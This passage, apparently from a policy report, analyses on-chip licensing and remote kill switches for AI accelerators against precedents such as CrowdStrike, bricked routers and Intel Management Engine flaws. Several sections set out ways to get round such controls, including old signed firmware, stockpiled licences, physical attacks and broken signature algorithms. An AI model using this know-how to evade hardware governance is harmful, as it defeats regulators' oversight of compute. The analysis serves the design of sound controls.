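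The exact number of disabled routers is uncertain. Early coverage, including The Hacker News (2024), put it at more than 600,000 across three models. Black Lotus Labs revised its report in June 2024 after hearing from a partner company, and now thinks the disabled routers were mainly made by ActionTec. About 179,000 internet addresses showing an ActionTec device disappeared. The provider may have taken other models offline to contain the damage.

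The cause is also only partly known. Black Lotus Labs is highly confident that someone deliberately destroyed the routers with a malicious firmware update, but it never recovered the destructive code. It suspects that the attacker got in through weak passwords or an exposed administration page, and it has not attributed the attack to anyone. The incident is therefore good evidence that attackers can brick hundreds of thousands of devices at once, but it doesn't show whether they could do so with stolen keys. It is also worrying that the destruction may have stayed within one provider only because the attacker chose to limit it. The attacker used a common piece of malware that had infected more than 330,000 internet addresses around the world that month, and nothing in the report suggests that a defence stopped the destruction from spreading.

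By far the largest of the three incidents involved no attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed Windows computers running its software. Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) put the number of affected computers at 8.5 million. CrowdStrike's *Executive Summary* (2024) explains that the software expected 20 input fields and the update supplied 21, which made the program read memory it should not have. The automatic check that should have rejected the file also had a bug.

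CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024) reports that the company released the update at 04:09 UTC and withdrew it 78 minutes later, at 05:27. Withdrawing it protected computers that had not yet received it but did not help those that had already crashed. The number of computers online did not return to about 99% of its usual level until 29 July. A regulator who sent a mistaken stop order to AI chips could face the same problem if the stopped chips could no longer receive a correction.

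The outage also shows why the number of affected devices is a poor measure of harm. Microsoft calculated that the update had reached less than 1% of all Windows machines, and attributed the wide effects to how many enterprises that run critical services use CrowdStrike. TRT World's *Faulty CrowdStrike update affected 8.5M Windows devices* (2024) lists grounded flights, broadcasters off the air, and customers without access to health care or banking.

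### The management controllers in AI servers

The closest precedent for AI data centres involves the baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer inside a server that lets administrators remotely monitor the machine, update its firmware and reinstall its operating system. It works below the operating system, so ordinary security software on the server can't monitor what it does. In AI data centres it also tracks GPU temperature and power use.

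In March 2025 the security company Eclypsium disclosed a flaw (CVE-2024-54085) in MegaRAC, BMC software from the firm AMI, that let a remote attacker take full administrative control without a password. According to SecurityWeek, millions of devices contain AMI's controllers, including some made by Nvidia, though Eclypsium had confirmed the flaw only in servers from HPE, Asus, ASRock and Lenovo. SecurityWeek also reported that the flaw resembled one found in 2023, and that investigators did not yet know whether it remained because of an incomplete fix for the earlier flaw.

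The US cybersecurity agency CISA added the flaw to its list of vulnerabilities that attackers are known to have exploited. NIST's record, *CVE-2024-54085*, gives 25 June 2025 as the date of the listing and 16 July as the deadline for federal agencies to act. Eclypsium's *A Historic First* says this was the first BMC flaw on the list, and that an attacker with this access could permanently damage hardware or trap thousands of servers in endless restarts. It doesn't report that attackers did either, and Eclypsium sells protection against this kind of flaw. The CISA listing establishes that somebody exploited the flaw, but not that anyone used it to shut down a data centre.

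Critics can cite this case as evidence that a privileged layer meant only to help the owner can contain a flaw that lets a stranger take control, and that similar flaws return after repairs. Supporters can answer that AI data centres already have a weak point that could be used to stop thousands of servers, so a licence check would not be the only one, or necessarily the worst.

The two risks can combine, however. In Petrie's design, each block's usage allowance returns to zero whenever the chip powers on, so a licence meant to last for days lasts only until the next restart. An attacker who controlled the BMCs could erase the current permissions of every GPU in a building by cutting the power to them. The GPUs would need fresh licences before doing any work, and the attacker could cut the power again as soon as those licences arrived. If the link to the licensing service was also down, the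 multi-day licences meant to cover such a gap would not keep the GPUs running.

### What AI-assisted attacks change

All these incidents predate the recent spread of AI hacking tools. On 24 November 2026, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). Only two months earlier, on 22 September, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were releasing patches at record rates but that nobody had seen a comparable rise in attacks.

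The NCSC said that attackers were exploiting the same kinds of weakness as before, but faster, more cheaply and more thoroughly, and that good practice would prevent nearly everything it had seen. A forgotten key that might once have gone unnoticed for years can now turn up in minutes. This matters for chip controls because attackers got into the modems through a misconfigured device and into the routers possibly through a weak password. Tools that can search cheaply and continuously are best at finding such ordinary mistakes.

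More capable AI systems may go further. On 1 December the NCSC published *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. KBY Technologies reports in *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* that two AI models had just solved the hardest hacking test built by Britain's AI Security Institute, and that nobody had planted a flaw in the test for them to find.

*UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reports that the agency, in its annual review, expects defenders to keep a structural advantage because they own or operate their systems and can change them. But the agency warns that they must invest to realise this advantage. An on-chip control would weaken the advantage, since the owner of a licensed chip may not alter the licence check, even in an emergency.

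The risk grows as chips age. *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure*, published by the British defence think tank RUSI, reports the NCSC's judgement that by 2028 attackers will probably use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale across critical infrastructure. An accelerator sold in 2027 with a flaw in its fixed circuits would fall into this category for the rest of its working life.

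None of this gives the probability of an attack on chip controls, but a rough calculation shows how the expected cost depends on it. It assumes a 1% chance each year of a week-long halt of all million chips, and a 0.1% chance of losing them permanently. The halt would cost $336 million, so its expected cost is about $3.40 per chip per year. The permanent loss has an expected cost of $30 per chip per year, nearly nine times as much, though it is a tenth as likely. If AI-assisted attacks tripled both probabilities, the total expected cost would rise from about $33 to about $100 per chip per year.

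A hundred dollars is a third of one per cent of the chip's price, which a supporter of controls could reasonably call affordable. The objection therefore has to rest on the harm to people who depend on the chips, and on the whole loss coming at once, when no owner could borrow capacity from another, rather than on the average cost of lost hardware. The calculation also implies that preventing permanent damage is worth more than shortening a halt when designing the chips.

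### Measures that limit how many chips stop

Petrie's safeguards against key theft include a separate key for each batch of chips, which would also limit the damage if somebody destroyed a key. If 20 keys covered 50,000 chips each, destroying one would cost $1.5 billion under the assumptions above, instead of $30 billion. If each key is as likely to fail as the single key was, the average loss stays the same because there are 20 keys to lose, but the worst case becomes much rarer, provided that the keys are separate. Keys that are stored in one vault, or that a single online service can use, would fail together.

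The Viasat attack supports the idea of separation. The damage stayed within one consumer section of the network, which another company ran for Viasat, while the government and mobility customers that Viasat managed directly kept their service. They were protected because their service had separate operational systems and staff, not just a separate customer list. The equivalent for AI chips would be separate licensing and update services for each batch, which would be expensive. A company that bought all its chips from one batch could still lose the use of all of them.

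Backups of the licensing key protect against its destruction, which did not happen in any of these incidents. They work well with expiring licences, because a stolen copy endangers the regulator's control far more than the owner's business. If chips stop on command, however, each backup is another key that somebody could use to shut down the fleet.

Staged updates have the best evidence behind them, at least for accidents. An operator sends a change to a small group first, checks the result, and then widens the release. CrowdStrike already staged new versions of its software, and customers could stay one or two versions behind. But it did not stage the updates it sent out quickly to keep up with new threats, and one of these crashed 8.5 million machines in July 2024. Four earlier updates of the same type had caused no trouble. If the first group had contained 1% of the machines, about 85,000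 would have crashed. CrowdStrike has since begun staging these updates too, and has given customers more control over when they receive them.

CrowdStrike skipped staged rollout where speed mattered most, and a regulator sending an emergency order to stop dangerous AI training would have a strong reason to do the same. Staging by the sender also doesn't protect against an attacker who has taken over the sender, as when Viasat's modems received commands simultaneously. The chips themselves would have to enforce the delay, for example by ignoring any stop order until several days had passed. That delay would make a kill switch safer for chip owners but of little use in the emergencies that are supposed to justify it.

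A designer could also have chips slow down instead of stopping when permission fails. At half speed, the cost of the million-chip halt would fall from $48 million to about $24 million a day, and many services could keep running, though less well. The modems and the Windows computers had no working equivalent. CrowdStrike had designed its software to tolerate bad content, but the safeguard did not catch this kind of fault. A reduced-speed mode would need testing against unexpected failures as well as expected ones, and it would not protect against malicious firmware that ignored it. It would also be less effective against smugglers than a full stop, because they could make up for some of the lost speed with more chips.

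A physical recovery path would let technicians on site restore a chip's firmware from a protected copy, whatever an attacker had done to the working one. Viasat's modems had such a path, so they could be reset, though this was awkward because they were scattered across many households. The US provider's routers apparently had no such path and had to be replaced. Recovery would be easier in data centres, which have staff on site and hardware valuable enough to be worth repairing. At eight chips to a server, a million chips fill 125,000 servers. If each server took 15 minutes, 500 technicians could finish in about 63 hours each, or roughly eight working days. Lost rent would come to less than half a billion dollars, compared with $30 billion for new chips. The recovery copy must also restore the licence check, or smugglers will use it to remove the control. Restoring the firmware wouldn't help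 if the licensing key had been destroyed, because that fault lies outside the firmware.

Exemptions for hospitals, emergency services and other critical users are meant to prevent harm that the arithmetic doesn't measure. The CrowdStrike outage strongly supports them, because who was affected mattered more than how many. But officials would have to know in advance who the critical users are. Many customers of the US provider lived in rural areas, where an ordinary home router may be the link to emergency services or a doctor, as Black Lotus Labs points out. Similarly, a hospital's software supplier may rent GPUs from a cloud company that doesn't know what they are used for. Smugglers would also want exempt chips most, so an exemption would be safer if it covered a particular building that inspectors can visit rather than a type of chip.

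## Offline licensing as a reply to the remote kill switch

Offline licensing eliminates the shutdown command, while separate keys, staged updates and exemptions limit the damage the command can do. A chip stops once it has done the work its licence allows, unless it has received another licence. In 2024 Petrie worked out a minimal version that chipmakers could deliver as a firmware update, even to chips they had already sold.

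### From start-up to halt

The licence is a small file with three entries: the ID of the chip it is for, the ID of the licence itself, and an allowance of clock cycles, the ticks that pace a chip's circuits. The regulator signs the file with a private key. The chip then goes through these steps:

1. Secure boot checks the manufacturer's signature on the firmware and rejects any version older than the minimum recorded in the chip.
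2. The firmware, which contains the licence check, looks in the chip's memory for an unused licence.
3. It tests whether the device ID matches the chip, whether the licence ID is higher than that of any licence already used, whether the allowance is reasonable (not negative, for example), and whether the signature matches the regulator's public key.
4. If no licence passes, the chip asks for one and refuses to compute.
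5. If a licence passes, the chip permanently records its ID, adds the allowance to a meter and works normally.
6. The meter counts down with each clock cycle. At zero the chip halts and returns to step 2.

The chip records the licence's ID before it starts work, so an owner can't use up a licence, cut the power and load the same file again.

Petrie's example licence allows 10¹⁵ cycles. A chip running at 1.7 GHz, or 1.7 billion cycles a second, uses them up in about 6.8 days. The licence has no expiry date, so an owner can leave it unused in March and still use it in September.

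Other meters are possible, but Petrie chose clock cycles because every AI chip can already count them and the aim was only to switch chips on or off. Many chips probably have several clocks, so the firmware could compare them to detect tampering. A cycle count still gives a regulator some control over large projects. If a chip performs 10¹⁵ arithmetic operations a second, one example licence covers about 6 × 10²⁰ operations. A training run of 10²⁶ operations, the reporting threshold in a since-lapsed US executive order, would then use at least 170,000 licences.

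Nvidia's product brief for the H100 lists secure boot, protection against old firmware and a way to revoke keys. Petrie infers from this that the H100 has all the essential parts for offline licensing. An important unknown is how much protected memory the chip has left for recording used licences.

### RAND's scheme and Intel's paid licences

Petrie simplified a broader idea from *Hardware-Enabled Governance Mechanisms*, a January 2024 RAND report by Kulp and Gonzales. According to O'Gara and colleagues, RAND's scheme combines a licence, a meter and a throttle. The meter could use the H100's existing counters, and the throttle could limit one function, such as memory transfers, without affecting the others.

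In this scheme, a chip whose licence has expired either shuts down or runs at reduced capacity. Reduced capacity is easier on an honest owner, but it deters smugglers only if the remaining capacity is very low. If unlicensed chips ran at half speed, a smuggler with 10,000 of them would have the computing power of 5,000 licensed chips, compared with 100 if they ran at 1%. For an honest owner, 1% is nearly a shutdown, although the chip could still save its work and report the problem.

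O'Gara and colleagues point to Intel On Demand, a commercial system in which customers buy licences that unlock certain functions of a processor they own. This is good evidence that a chipmaker can build signed permissions into a product and find buyers for it, but not that buyers would accept an export licence. Intel wants its customers to have the licences, and a customer without one still has a working processor. A regulator would require licences so that it could refuse some of them, and a refusal would disable the whole chip.

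### What the design removes from the critics' target

Reber's comparison with a car dealer who keeps a remote control for the parking brake doesn't fit an offline licence very well. The chip has no function for receiving a stop order, so an intruder can't stop it by forging one. Nobody can recall a licence once the regulator has issued it, which gives the owner some protection against a hasty or mistaken decision.

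The chip doesn't need a network connection either. Petrie suggests that the owner of an isolated data centre could collect the device IDs, send them to the regulator by email or through a web portal, and load the licences it sends back. No information about the workload has to leave the chip. However, the regulator might ask applicants who they are, where the chips are and what they are for, so the licence application could still raise some of the same privacy concerns.

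Signing is also easier to protect. A million chips on the example licence would need about 147,000 licences a day, or fewer than two a second, compared with 23,000 a second in Petrie's 2025 design. More importantly, the regulator can sign licences in advance, because the chip doesn't send a fresh random challenge for each one. Staff could sign a week's licences in one session on a machine that is never connected to the internet.

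Three of the critics' concerns remain. A thief with the regulator's private key could issue licences to anyone. The manufacturer's firmware key is more dangerous, because the firmware stores the regulator's public key, and someone able to sign firmware could replace that key or delete the licence check. The chip also still stops working unless it has a valid licence.

### When no licence arrives

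Under this scheme, a regulator switches off a chip by not sending it a new licence, and supporters intend this. Petrie writes that if a very dangerous capability appeared in an AI system, regulators could delay licences more broadly, and *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) includes offline licensing in its "Compute Pause Button". But a chip can't distinguish a deliberate refusal from a failed server. In Petrie's arrangement, the regulator would sign the licences and the chipmakers might distribute them, so a breakdown at either could have the same effect as a refusal.

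Suppose every licence lasts T days, each chip renews only when its licence runs out, and renewals are spread evenly over time. If no new licences arrive for d days (where d is at most T), the chips due for renewal in that period stop, which is a share d/T of the fleet. With seven-day licences, a two-day outage stops 2/7 of the chips, or about 29%, which is about 286,000 chips in a fleet of a million.

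The stopped chips are idle for half the outage on average, so the loss in chip-days is the total number of chips multiplied by d²/2T. For the two-day outage, that is about 286,000 chip-days, or $14 million at the earlier rent of $2 an hour. Because d is squared, an outage twice as long costs four times as much.

These averages understate the effect on large training runs, which usually need all their chips at once. If the eight GPUs in one server renewed on independent dates, the chance that all eight kept running through a two-day outage would be (5/7)⁸, or about 7%. For a job on thousands of GPUs, it would be practically zero. An operator would do better to renew all the chips on one job together and stagger the renewal dates across jobs. The outage would then stop about 29% of the jobs instead of nearly all.

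The simplest protection against outages is to renew licences early. Petrie recommends storing several licences on the chip if possible. If a chip fetches its next seven-day licence when half of the current one is left, it always has at least three and a half days remaining when an outage begins, so a two-day outage does not stop it. However, refusing a licence then takes longer to stop a chip, because one that has just renewed can run for another ten and a half days.

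| Licence and renewal rule | Chips stopped by a 2-day outage | Chips stopped by a 5-day outage | Longest a chip can run after a refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days, renewed at expiry | 29% | 71% | 7 days |
| 7 days, renewed with 3.5 days left | None | 21% | 10.5 days |
| 7 days, renewed with 7 days left | None | None | 14 days |
| 14 days, renewed at expiry | 14% | 36% | 14 days |

The regulator's worst-case delay is the same in the last two rows, but the short licence with a spare protects owners much better than the long licence without one. One-day licences with six days in reserve would do better still. Every chip would survive a six-day outage, and a chip refused new licences would stop within seven days.

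No renewal rule can greatly shorten the time a chip keeps running after its renewal is refused. If every chip has to survive a six-day outage, a refused chip can also run for at least six more days, because it receives nothing in either case. A delay of a week or two may be acceptable for smuggled chips, or for a training run that lasts months, but a shutdown that slow would be useless against an AI system that was already attacking computers.

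### Stockpiles, restarts and spare fuses

Licences saved to cover outages could also keep chips running after a regulator refuses to issue more. An owner who expects a refusal could request more licences than the chips need and save the rest. Ten of Petrie's example licences would keep a chip running for 68 days, whenever the owner chose to use them. Petrie proposes that regulators require an attestation that a chip has used its earlier licences before they issue more. This would let regulators limit the reserve to a size they choose, but it would also show them how heavily each chip was being used.

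A restart erases whatever is left of a licence, as in Petrie's 2025 design. Preserving the remainder would require memory that the chip can rewrite but an attacker can't. A restart at a random moment erases half a licence on average, or 3.4 days in the example. A chip with a spare licence in memory can load it and keep running.

The more awkward limit comes from the record of used licences. An owner who could erase that record could reuse one licence forever, so Petrie suggests storing the record in the chip's unused fuses. Each new licence has to burn at least one fuse, and the chip may have only tens or hundreds to spare.

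Under the example licence, 100 spare fuses would last a chip less than two years. To last five years without restarts, each licence would have to cover about 18 days. If the chip also restarted once a month, it would use at least 60 licences in five years. Using two a month would take 120 fuses, more than the 100 available, so each licence would have to last the full month. One-day licences, the best choice in the outage calculation, would need more than 1,800 fuses. Petrie accepts that larger allowances are the likely answer, so a shortage of fuses on existing chips could push a regulator towards slow revocation.

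An attacker could also sabotage a chip by repeatedly cutting its power while an automatic service kept supplying licences, until the chip had no fuses left to record another.

For chips without suitable memory, Petrie proposes an alternative to the fuses in which the regulator signs a request containing a fresh random number at each start-up. The chip would then not need a record of old approvals. But owners could no longer keep spare approvals for use after a restart, and the regulator would have to sign requests as they came in, which would again expose the signing key to online attack. A data centre that lost power while the licensing service was down would stay down until the service returned. The fuses are probably better for honest owners, if the chip has enough of them.

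### How an owner could get round the licence

Petrie acknowledges that the easiest way to avoid the licence check is to run firmware that doesn't contain it. Secure boot and the recorded minimum firmware version are meant to prevent this, but they work only if the update has raised that minimum. A chip whose owner never installed the update has no licence check. Regulators would need an attestation from each chip that the old versions no longer work.

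Setting a minimum version still leaves a gap. Suppose that a smuggler's chip accepts version 7 or later, that version 9 has a flaw that disables the licence check, and that version 10 fixes it. Cooperative owners install version 10 and raise their chips' minimum to match. The smuggler installs version 9, whose signature is still valid, and keeps it. One flawed release would let the owner of any chip last updated before it escape the licence check, so manufacturers would have to test each version very thoroughly.

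Copying a licence to many chips is harder if each chip has an ID its owner can't change. The meter is easier to attack, because an owner might interfere with the wires that carry its readings. Petrie would take several readings and have the chip discard its remaining allowance if they disagreed, but a faulty sensor could make an honest owner's chip do the same. An owner might also find a way to use the chip without triggering the comparison between meter and allowance, or might disable the halt. Petrie says only that the defences for the halt "will depend on the implementation". That is fair for a design sketch, but it leaves open how to protect the halt, which the rest of the scheme relies on.

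Against leaked keys, Petrie suggests a quorum signature on each licence, perhaps from two-thirds of an approved group of regulators.

The design gives little protection against an owner with laboratory equipment. Petrie concedes that it is vulnerable to physical attack unless chipmakers change the hardware, but argues that such attacks may be expensive and hard to repeat reliably on thousands of chips. That is plausible for a smuggler who wants to resell chips quickly, but less so for a state that can spend heavily on developing one method and then train technicians to apply it. Petrie proposes adding unannounced inspections, outside reviewers and rewards for people who report flaws, partly because a chipmaker might prefer a cheap mechanism that doesn't bother its customers.

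### If the signature algorithm fails

These safeguards work only if nobody can forge a signature without the private key. If the signature algorithm were broken, an attacker could compute the private key from the public key in every chip, without having to steal it from a vault. A quorum signature would also fail if all its members used the same algorithm.

AI systems have made this a practical concern for designers of chips that will be used for years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reported in July that researchers using its model had significantly weakened HAWK, a signature scheme designed to resist quantum computers. No production system was affected. At the end of November the company published an attack on structured lattices, the mathematics behind the main post-quantum standards. SMBlog's *The NSA's New Advisory on Encryption Algorithms* (2026),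 by the computer scientist Steven Bellovin, calls that result academically very interesting but of little immediate use, because the attack would need a quantum computer larger than the universe. NIST (2026) said on 3 December that it remained confident in its post-quantum standards.

The warning that matters more for existing chips came on 2 December, when US agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries that affected some cryptography now in use but didn't pose "an immediate and widespread threat" (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The same day, the NSA told operators of national security systems to move to post-quantum algorithms faster and to look for several older methods it doesn't approve. The government won't say which algorithms the discoveries affect, as Soghoian (2026) complains in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*.

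Specialists have looked for signs of a new attack in the NSA's list. The list includes elliptic-curve signatures with 256-bit keys, which are popular in hardware because they are short and quick to check. P-256 is the best-known curve of this size. Valsorda (2026), in *What to Make of the NSA Advisory*, concludes that these curves are probably broken or much weaker than people thought. Hurst (2026), in *Why the NSA wants you to hurry*, is less sure. The NSA's earlier guidance already preferred the larger P-384 curve and RSA, an older algorithm, with keys of at least 3,072 bits, so the list might look the same without any new attack.

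Browser makers' decisions are stronger evidence against P-256. Garrett (2026), in *What do we do with keys?*, points out that Chrome will stop trusting P-256 for certificates used to verify other certificates, but will still trust 2,048-bit RSA, which is weaker by standard estimates. That is hard to explain unless something has changed. Petersson (2026), in *Are Your Hardware Keys Still Safe?*, adds that the security writer Bruce Schneier has heard from a reliable source that P-256 is broken. This is second-hand, and nobody has said publicly what an attack would cost, but a designer should still treat P-256 as suspect.

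The cost of computing a regulator's licensing key matters because one success would unlock many chips. Garrett discusses the security chips in ordinary computers, and says most of those more than a couple of years old support only P-256 and 2,048-bit RSA. Garrett estimates that physically extracting a key from one costs at most a few tens of thousands of dollars, so a mathematical attack that costs more doesn't make the chip much less safe. This reasoning doesn't apply to the licensing key. If computing it cost $10 million, a smuggler with 10,000 chips would pay $1,000 a chip, a thirtieth of the $30,000 price assumed earlier.

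In Petrie's 2024 design, the regulator's algorithm is fairly easy to replace. The public key and the code that uses it are both in the firmware, so the manufacturer can replace them with an update. But a smuggler would keep the old firmware and forge licences for it, so the update protects only chips whose owners still cooperate.

The manufacturer's own public key is in the root of trust, where an update may not reach it. The H100 can revoke a single key, but that doesn't help if a chip's fixed start-up program supports only one algorithm and that algorithm is insecure. Petrie's 2025 security blocks would also make the regulator's key permanent, and according to Ansari they check elliptic-curve signatures with small dedicated circuits. If they used a 256-bit curve and that curve were broken, the only remedy would be new chips. The NSA warns, in guidance quoted by Matishak and Martin, that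 buying equipment without quantum-resistant protection could "require costly hardware replacement".

One answer is to fix a post-quantum algorithm in the silicon instead. The usual candidate is ML-DSA, NIST's main post-quantum signature standard, which Valsorda thinks is holding up well. Schneier (2026), in *NSA Urging Rapid Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography*, was surprised by the NSA's advice because these algorithms are all relatively new. HAWK shows what can happen to a new scheme, although it was only a candidate and ML-DSA has had much more scrutiny. But ML-DSA rests on structured lattices, and Anthropic says its November result lowers long-term confidence in them. A chip sold in 2028 might still be in use in 2035, and nobody can responsibly promise that any of these algorithms will last that long.

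A chip could instead require two signatures based on different mathematics, such as ML-DSA and RSA. A forger would then have to break both. Valsorda recommends a similar combination for logging in to servers. In a licensing scheme, however, losing either private key would stop every chip. For the manufacturer's key, designers could also use hash-based signatures, which avoid lattices and elliptic curves. Common versions can sign only a limited number of messages per key, so they suit occasional firmware releases better than millions of licences.

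Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that officials emphasise agility, the ability to change algorithms, over faith in any one of them. This favours Petrie's firmware licence over a version fixed in silicon, at least for now, even though the fixed version is harder for an owner to remove. The new algorithm must also replace the old one completely, because a forger will use the weaker one if a chip accepts both. The manufacturer therefore has to disable the old algorithm on every chip while keeping chips that missed the update running.

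Agility at the lowest level carries a risk that Reber and O'Grady would recognise, because anyone able to replace a chip's root key controls everything the chip will run from then on. A manufacturer that kept this power could repair its chips after a cryptographic break, but a thief who obtained it could lock the manufacturer out. Requiring someone to approve the change at the machine would stop a remote takeover, but a smuggler would withhold approval and keep the broken algorithm.

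## What the Intel Management Engine shows about privileged subsystems

Every licensing design relies on a part of the chip that runs below the owner's software and that the owner can't change. Intel has built such a part, the Management Engine (later called the Converged Security and Management Engine), into most of its chipsets since 2008, so there is a long public record of what goes wrong in one.

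### A computer inside the chipset

The Intel Management Engine is a separate controller inside the chipset, which connects a computer's main processor to its other parts. Researchers at the security company Positive Technologies reverse-engineered version 11 in 2017, and *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode* describes it. The engine has a 32-bit core descended from Intel's old 486 processor, its own encryption hardware and its own file system, and it runs a modified version of MINIX, a small operating system. It sets up the clocks and power management and then starts the main processor, so a modern Intel computer can't start without valid engine firmware. The engine runs whenever the motherboard has power, even while the main processor is off.

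The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a US digital-rights group, wrote in May 2017 that the engine had direct access to the computer's memory, screen, keyboard and network. Intel keeps the code secret, and the engine runs only modules that Intel has signed.

Active Management Technology (AMT) is an optional module for businesses. It lets administrators remotely control a computer's screen, start the computer from another operating system or install a new one, much as the management controllers in servers do. AMT accepts remote connections only after someone has enabled and provisioned it, and provisioning includes setting a password.

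### Flaws from 2017 to 2026

| Flaw | Access needed | Effect | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMT login bypass, May 2017 (CVE-2017-5689) | A network connection to a computer with AMT provisioned | Remote control without the password | Firmware update, or disabling AMT |
| Advisory SA-00086, November 2017 | Mostly local access | Unauthorised code running inside the engine | Firmware update, which an attacker can physically reverse on some chipsets |
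| Boot-ROM flaw, May 2019 (CVE-2019-0090) | Control of certain other chipset components, in some cases through physical access | Possible theft of the engine's keys and control of its start-up | New hardware; on older chipsets, updates that block known attacks |
| AMT flaw, August 2026 (CVE-2026-20715) | A network connection, with no login | Denial of service | Firmware update |
| Engine flaw, August 2026 (CVE-2026-6726) | A privileged user on the computer | Greater privileges, and altered data | Firmware update |

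The AMT bypass scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity, but most owners had some protection because manufacturers commonly shipped AMT unprovisioned. But on some Windows computers, an ordinary user could provision it and take complete control. The EFF added that finding AMT switched off didn't prove a computer was safe, because an intruder might have disabled it after an attack.

The boot-ROM flaw is the most relevant to AI chips because it was in the root of trust. A hardware guard keeps other parts of the chipset out of the engine's memory. On the affected chipsets the guard was off at startup, and according to Intel (2020) the boot program turned it on only after several hundred microseconds. SecurityWeek reported that a partner company had told Intel about the flaw before Positive Technologies found it independently and called it unfixable. Intel responded with updates that close the known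 routes to the engine's memory. The updates help, but nobody can rewrite the boot program in chips already sold.

Intel lists ten functions of the engine that the flaw could compromise, and two of them resemble on-chip governance. The engine enforces copy protection for films, which restricts the computer's owner for someone else's benefit. Intel says that if an attacker broke this protection, film companies would no longer trust that computer, "with no recovery". On some servers, the engine also limits power use and reports measurements. The flaw could allow those servers to exceed their power limits and make their measurements untrustworthy. An attacker who did the same to an AI chip would defeat the mechanisms that limit and measure its use.

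Offline licensing also relies on chips rejecting old firmware, and Intel's record on this is mixed. Four of the eight chipset families in its white paper had no hardware protection against reinstalling an old version, so someone with physical access could bring back the 2017 flaws. The other four had the protection, but it worked only with support from the computer's manufacturer.

Positive Technologies also warned that extracting one key from a single computer would remove a layer of protection from every other computer with the same generation of Intel chipset (quoted on the Linux news site LWN in jake, 2020, *Intel x86 Root of Trust*). Each chipset has its own secret key, but Intel encrypts those keys with a hardware key that the whole generation shares. An attacker with the shared key would still need each computer's encrypted key.

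Flaws continue to appear. GCVE's *CVE-2025-20037* (2025) describes one in the engine's firmware that could let a privileged local user gain further privileges. Intel issued a high-severity advisory in February 2026 and two more advisories on 11 August, one rated high and the other medium. One of the August flaws (Intel, 2026) affects firmware branches from version 11, which Positive Technologies took apart in 2017, to version 20, so the faulty code may have gone unnoticed for years. To Intel's credit, its own employees found both of the August flaws in the table. A count of flaws doesn't measure harm, because researchers examine the engine unusually closely. But after 18 years, Intel, one of the world's most experienced chipmakers, is still finding serious mistakes in it.

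### An attack that needed no flaw

In 2017 Microsoft found that PLATINUM, a well-resourced hacking group that had targeted organisations in South and Southeast Asia, was moving files through Intel's Active Management Technology (AMT). Its file-transfer tool used an AMT feature that gives administrators a text connection to a computer. This connection bypasses the operating system, so a firewall or monitoring program on the same computer can't detect the traffic. Microsoft had found the tool on only a few computers, according to SecurityBrief New Zealand.

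According to a report on MacSurfer, PLATINUM didn't exploit a flaw in AMT. The group needed AMT to be switched on, and then used it as Intel had designed it. The attacker who targeted Viasat's modems likewise sent ordinary management commands. A patch can prevent such misuse only by removing the feature or restricting who may use it, and a proof that AMT worked exactly as specified would not have stopped the group.

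### The off switch that Intel did not advertise

After the AMT bypass, the EFF demanded that Intel document the modules in each engine, let customers audit the code, and offer a supported way to disable the engine. For owners who need the engine for another security feature, such as checking the computer's start-up firmware, it demanded a minimal version that does little else. The EFF argued that vulnerabilities are inevitable, so owners must be able to remove code that might contain them. It warned that Intel's processors might otherwise be unsuitable for many kinds of critical infrastructure.

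The Management Engine already had a partial off switch. In August 2017 Positive Technologies reported that configuration files from Intel's tools for motherboard makers contained a setting labelled "High Assurance Platform (HAP) enable". High Assurance Platform was a trusted-computing programme linked to the US National Security Agency. When the researchers switched the setting on, the engine started the main processor as usual but didn't load most of its own software.

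Intel confirmed it had added the setting for equipment manufacturers whose customer was evaluating the programme. It said the setting had undergone only limited testing and was not officially supported. Intel didn't say why the customer wanted it. The Register's *Intel ME controller chip has secret kill switch* (2017) suggested that the NSA might want to disable a feature that presents a security risk. If so, the agency wanted much the same protection that the EFF was requesting for everyone.

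The setting leaves the engine's boot program and four other components running, and Positive Technologies acknowledged that flaws in these remain exploitable. In *Disabling Intel ME 11 via undocumented mode*, a message to a mailing list for firmware developers, Pearson (2017) objected that the engine was "limited but NOT disabled". The boot-ROM flaw that Intel disclosed in 2019 was in a part that the setting leaves running.

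Other owners had tried to delete the engine's code with a free tool called me_cleaner. If they deleted too much, the computer wouldn't start. Sometimes it started but shut down after about 30 minutes, because the engine had gone into a recovery mode that works only for a limited time.

### Why a regulator cannot grant the EFF's main demand

Supporters of on-chip controls can take some encouragement from that 30-minute shutdown, which suggests that tying a privileged subsystem to the start-up process makes it hard to remove. People also bought ordinary Intel computers that stop working when the owner removes the subsystem. Most of them probably didn't know this, so their purchases aren't evidence that a data centre would knowingly buy a chip with an export licence.

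Intel made the HAP setting for a particular kind of customer and didn't document it, but researchers found it by reading files from publicly available tools. If an AI chip had a similar setting for military buyers, smugglers would look for it first. It would be safer for designers to leave the setting out and give exempt users very large licences tied to the IDs of particular chips, so that there is no hidden switch to find.

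The EFF's demand for an off switch is harder to accommodate. If the owner can disable a licence check, so can a smuggler, and the check no longer enforces anything. A regulator could accept the demands for documentation and audits without losing control of the chips. Owners would then know what the check does and might find its flaws before an attacker did. But they would still have to wait for the manufacturer to fix the flaws, and the EFF wanted an off switch largely because owners can't always wait.

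A regulator might instead let owners remove every privileged function except the licence check. This resembles the minimal engine the EFF requested, except that the EFF would allow only functions that protect the owner. It wrote that a copy-protection module "actively working against the user's interests" should never come preinstalled by default. The EFF was writing about Intel's chipsets, but its description also fits an export-licence check on an AI chip. Making the check smaller would reduce the security risk but would not answer this objection.

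### Intel's remote lock for stolen laptops

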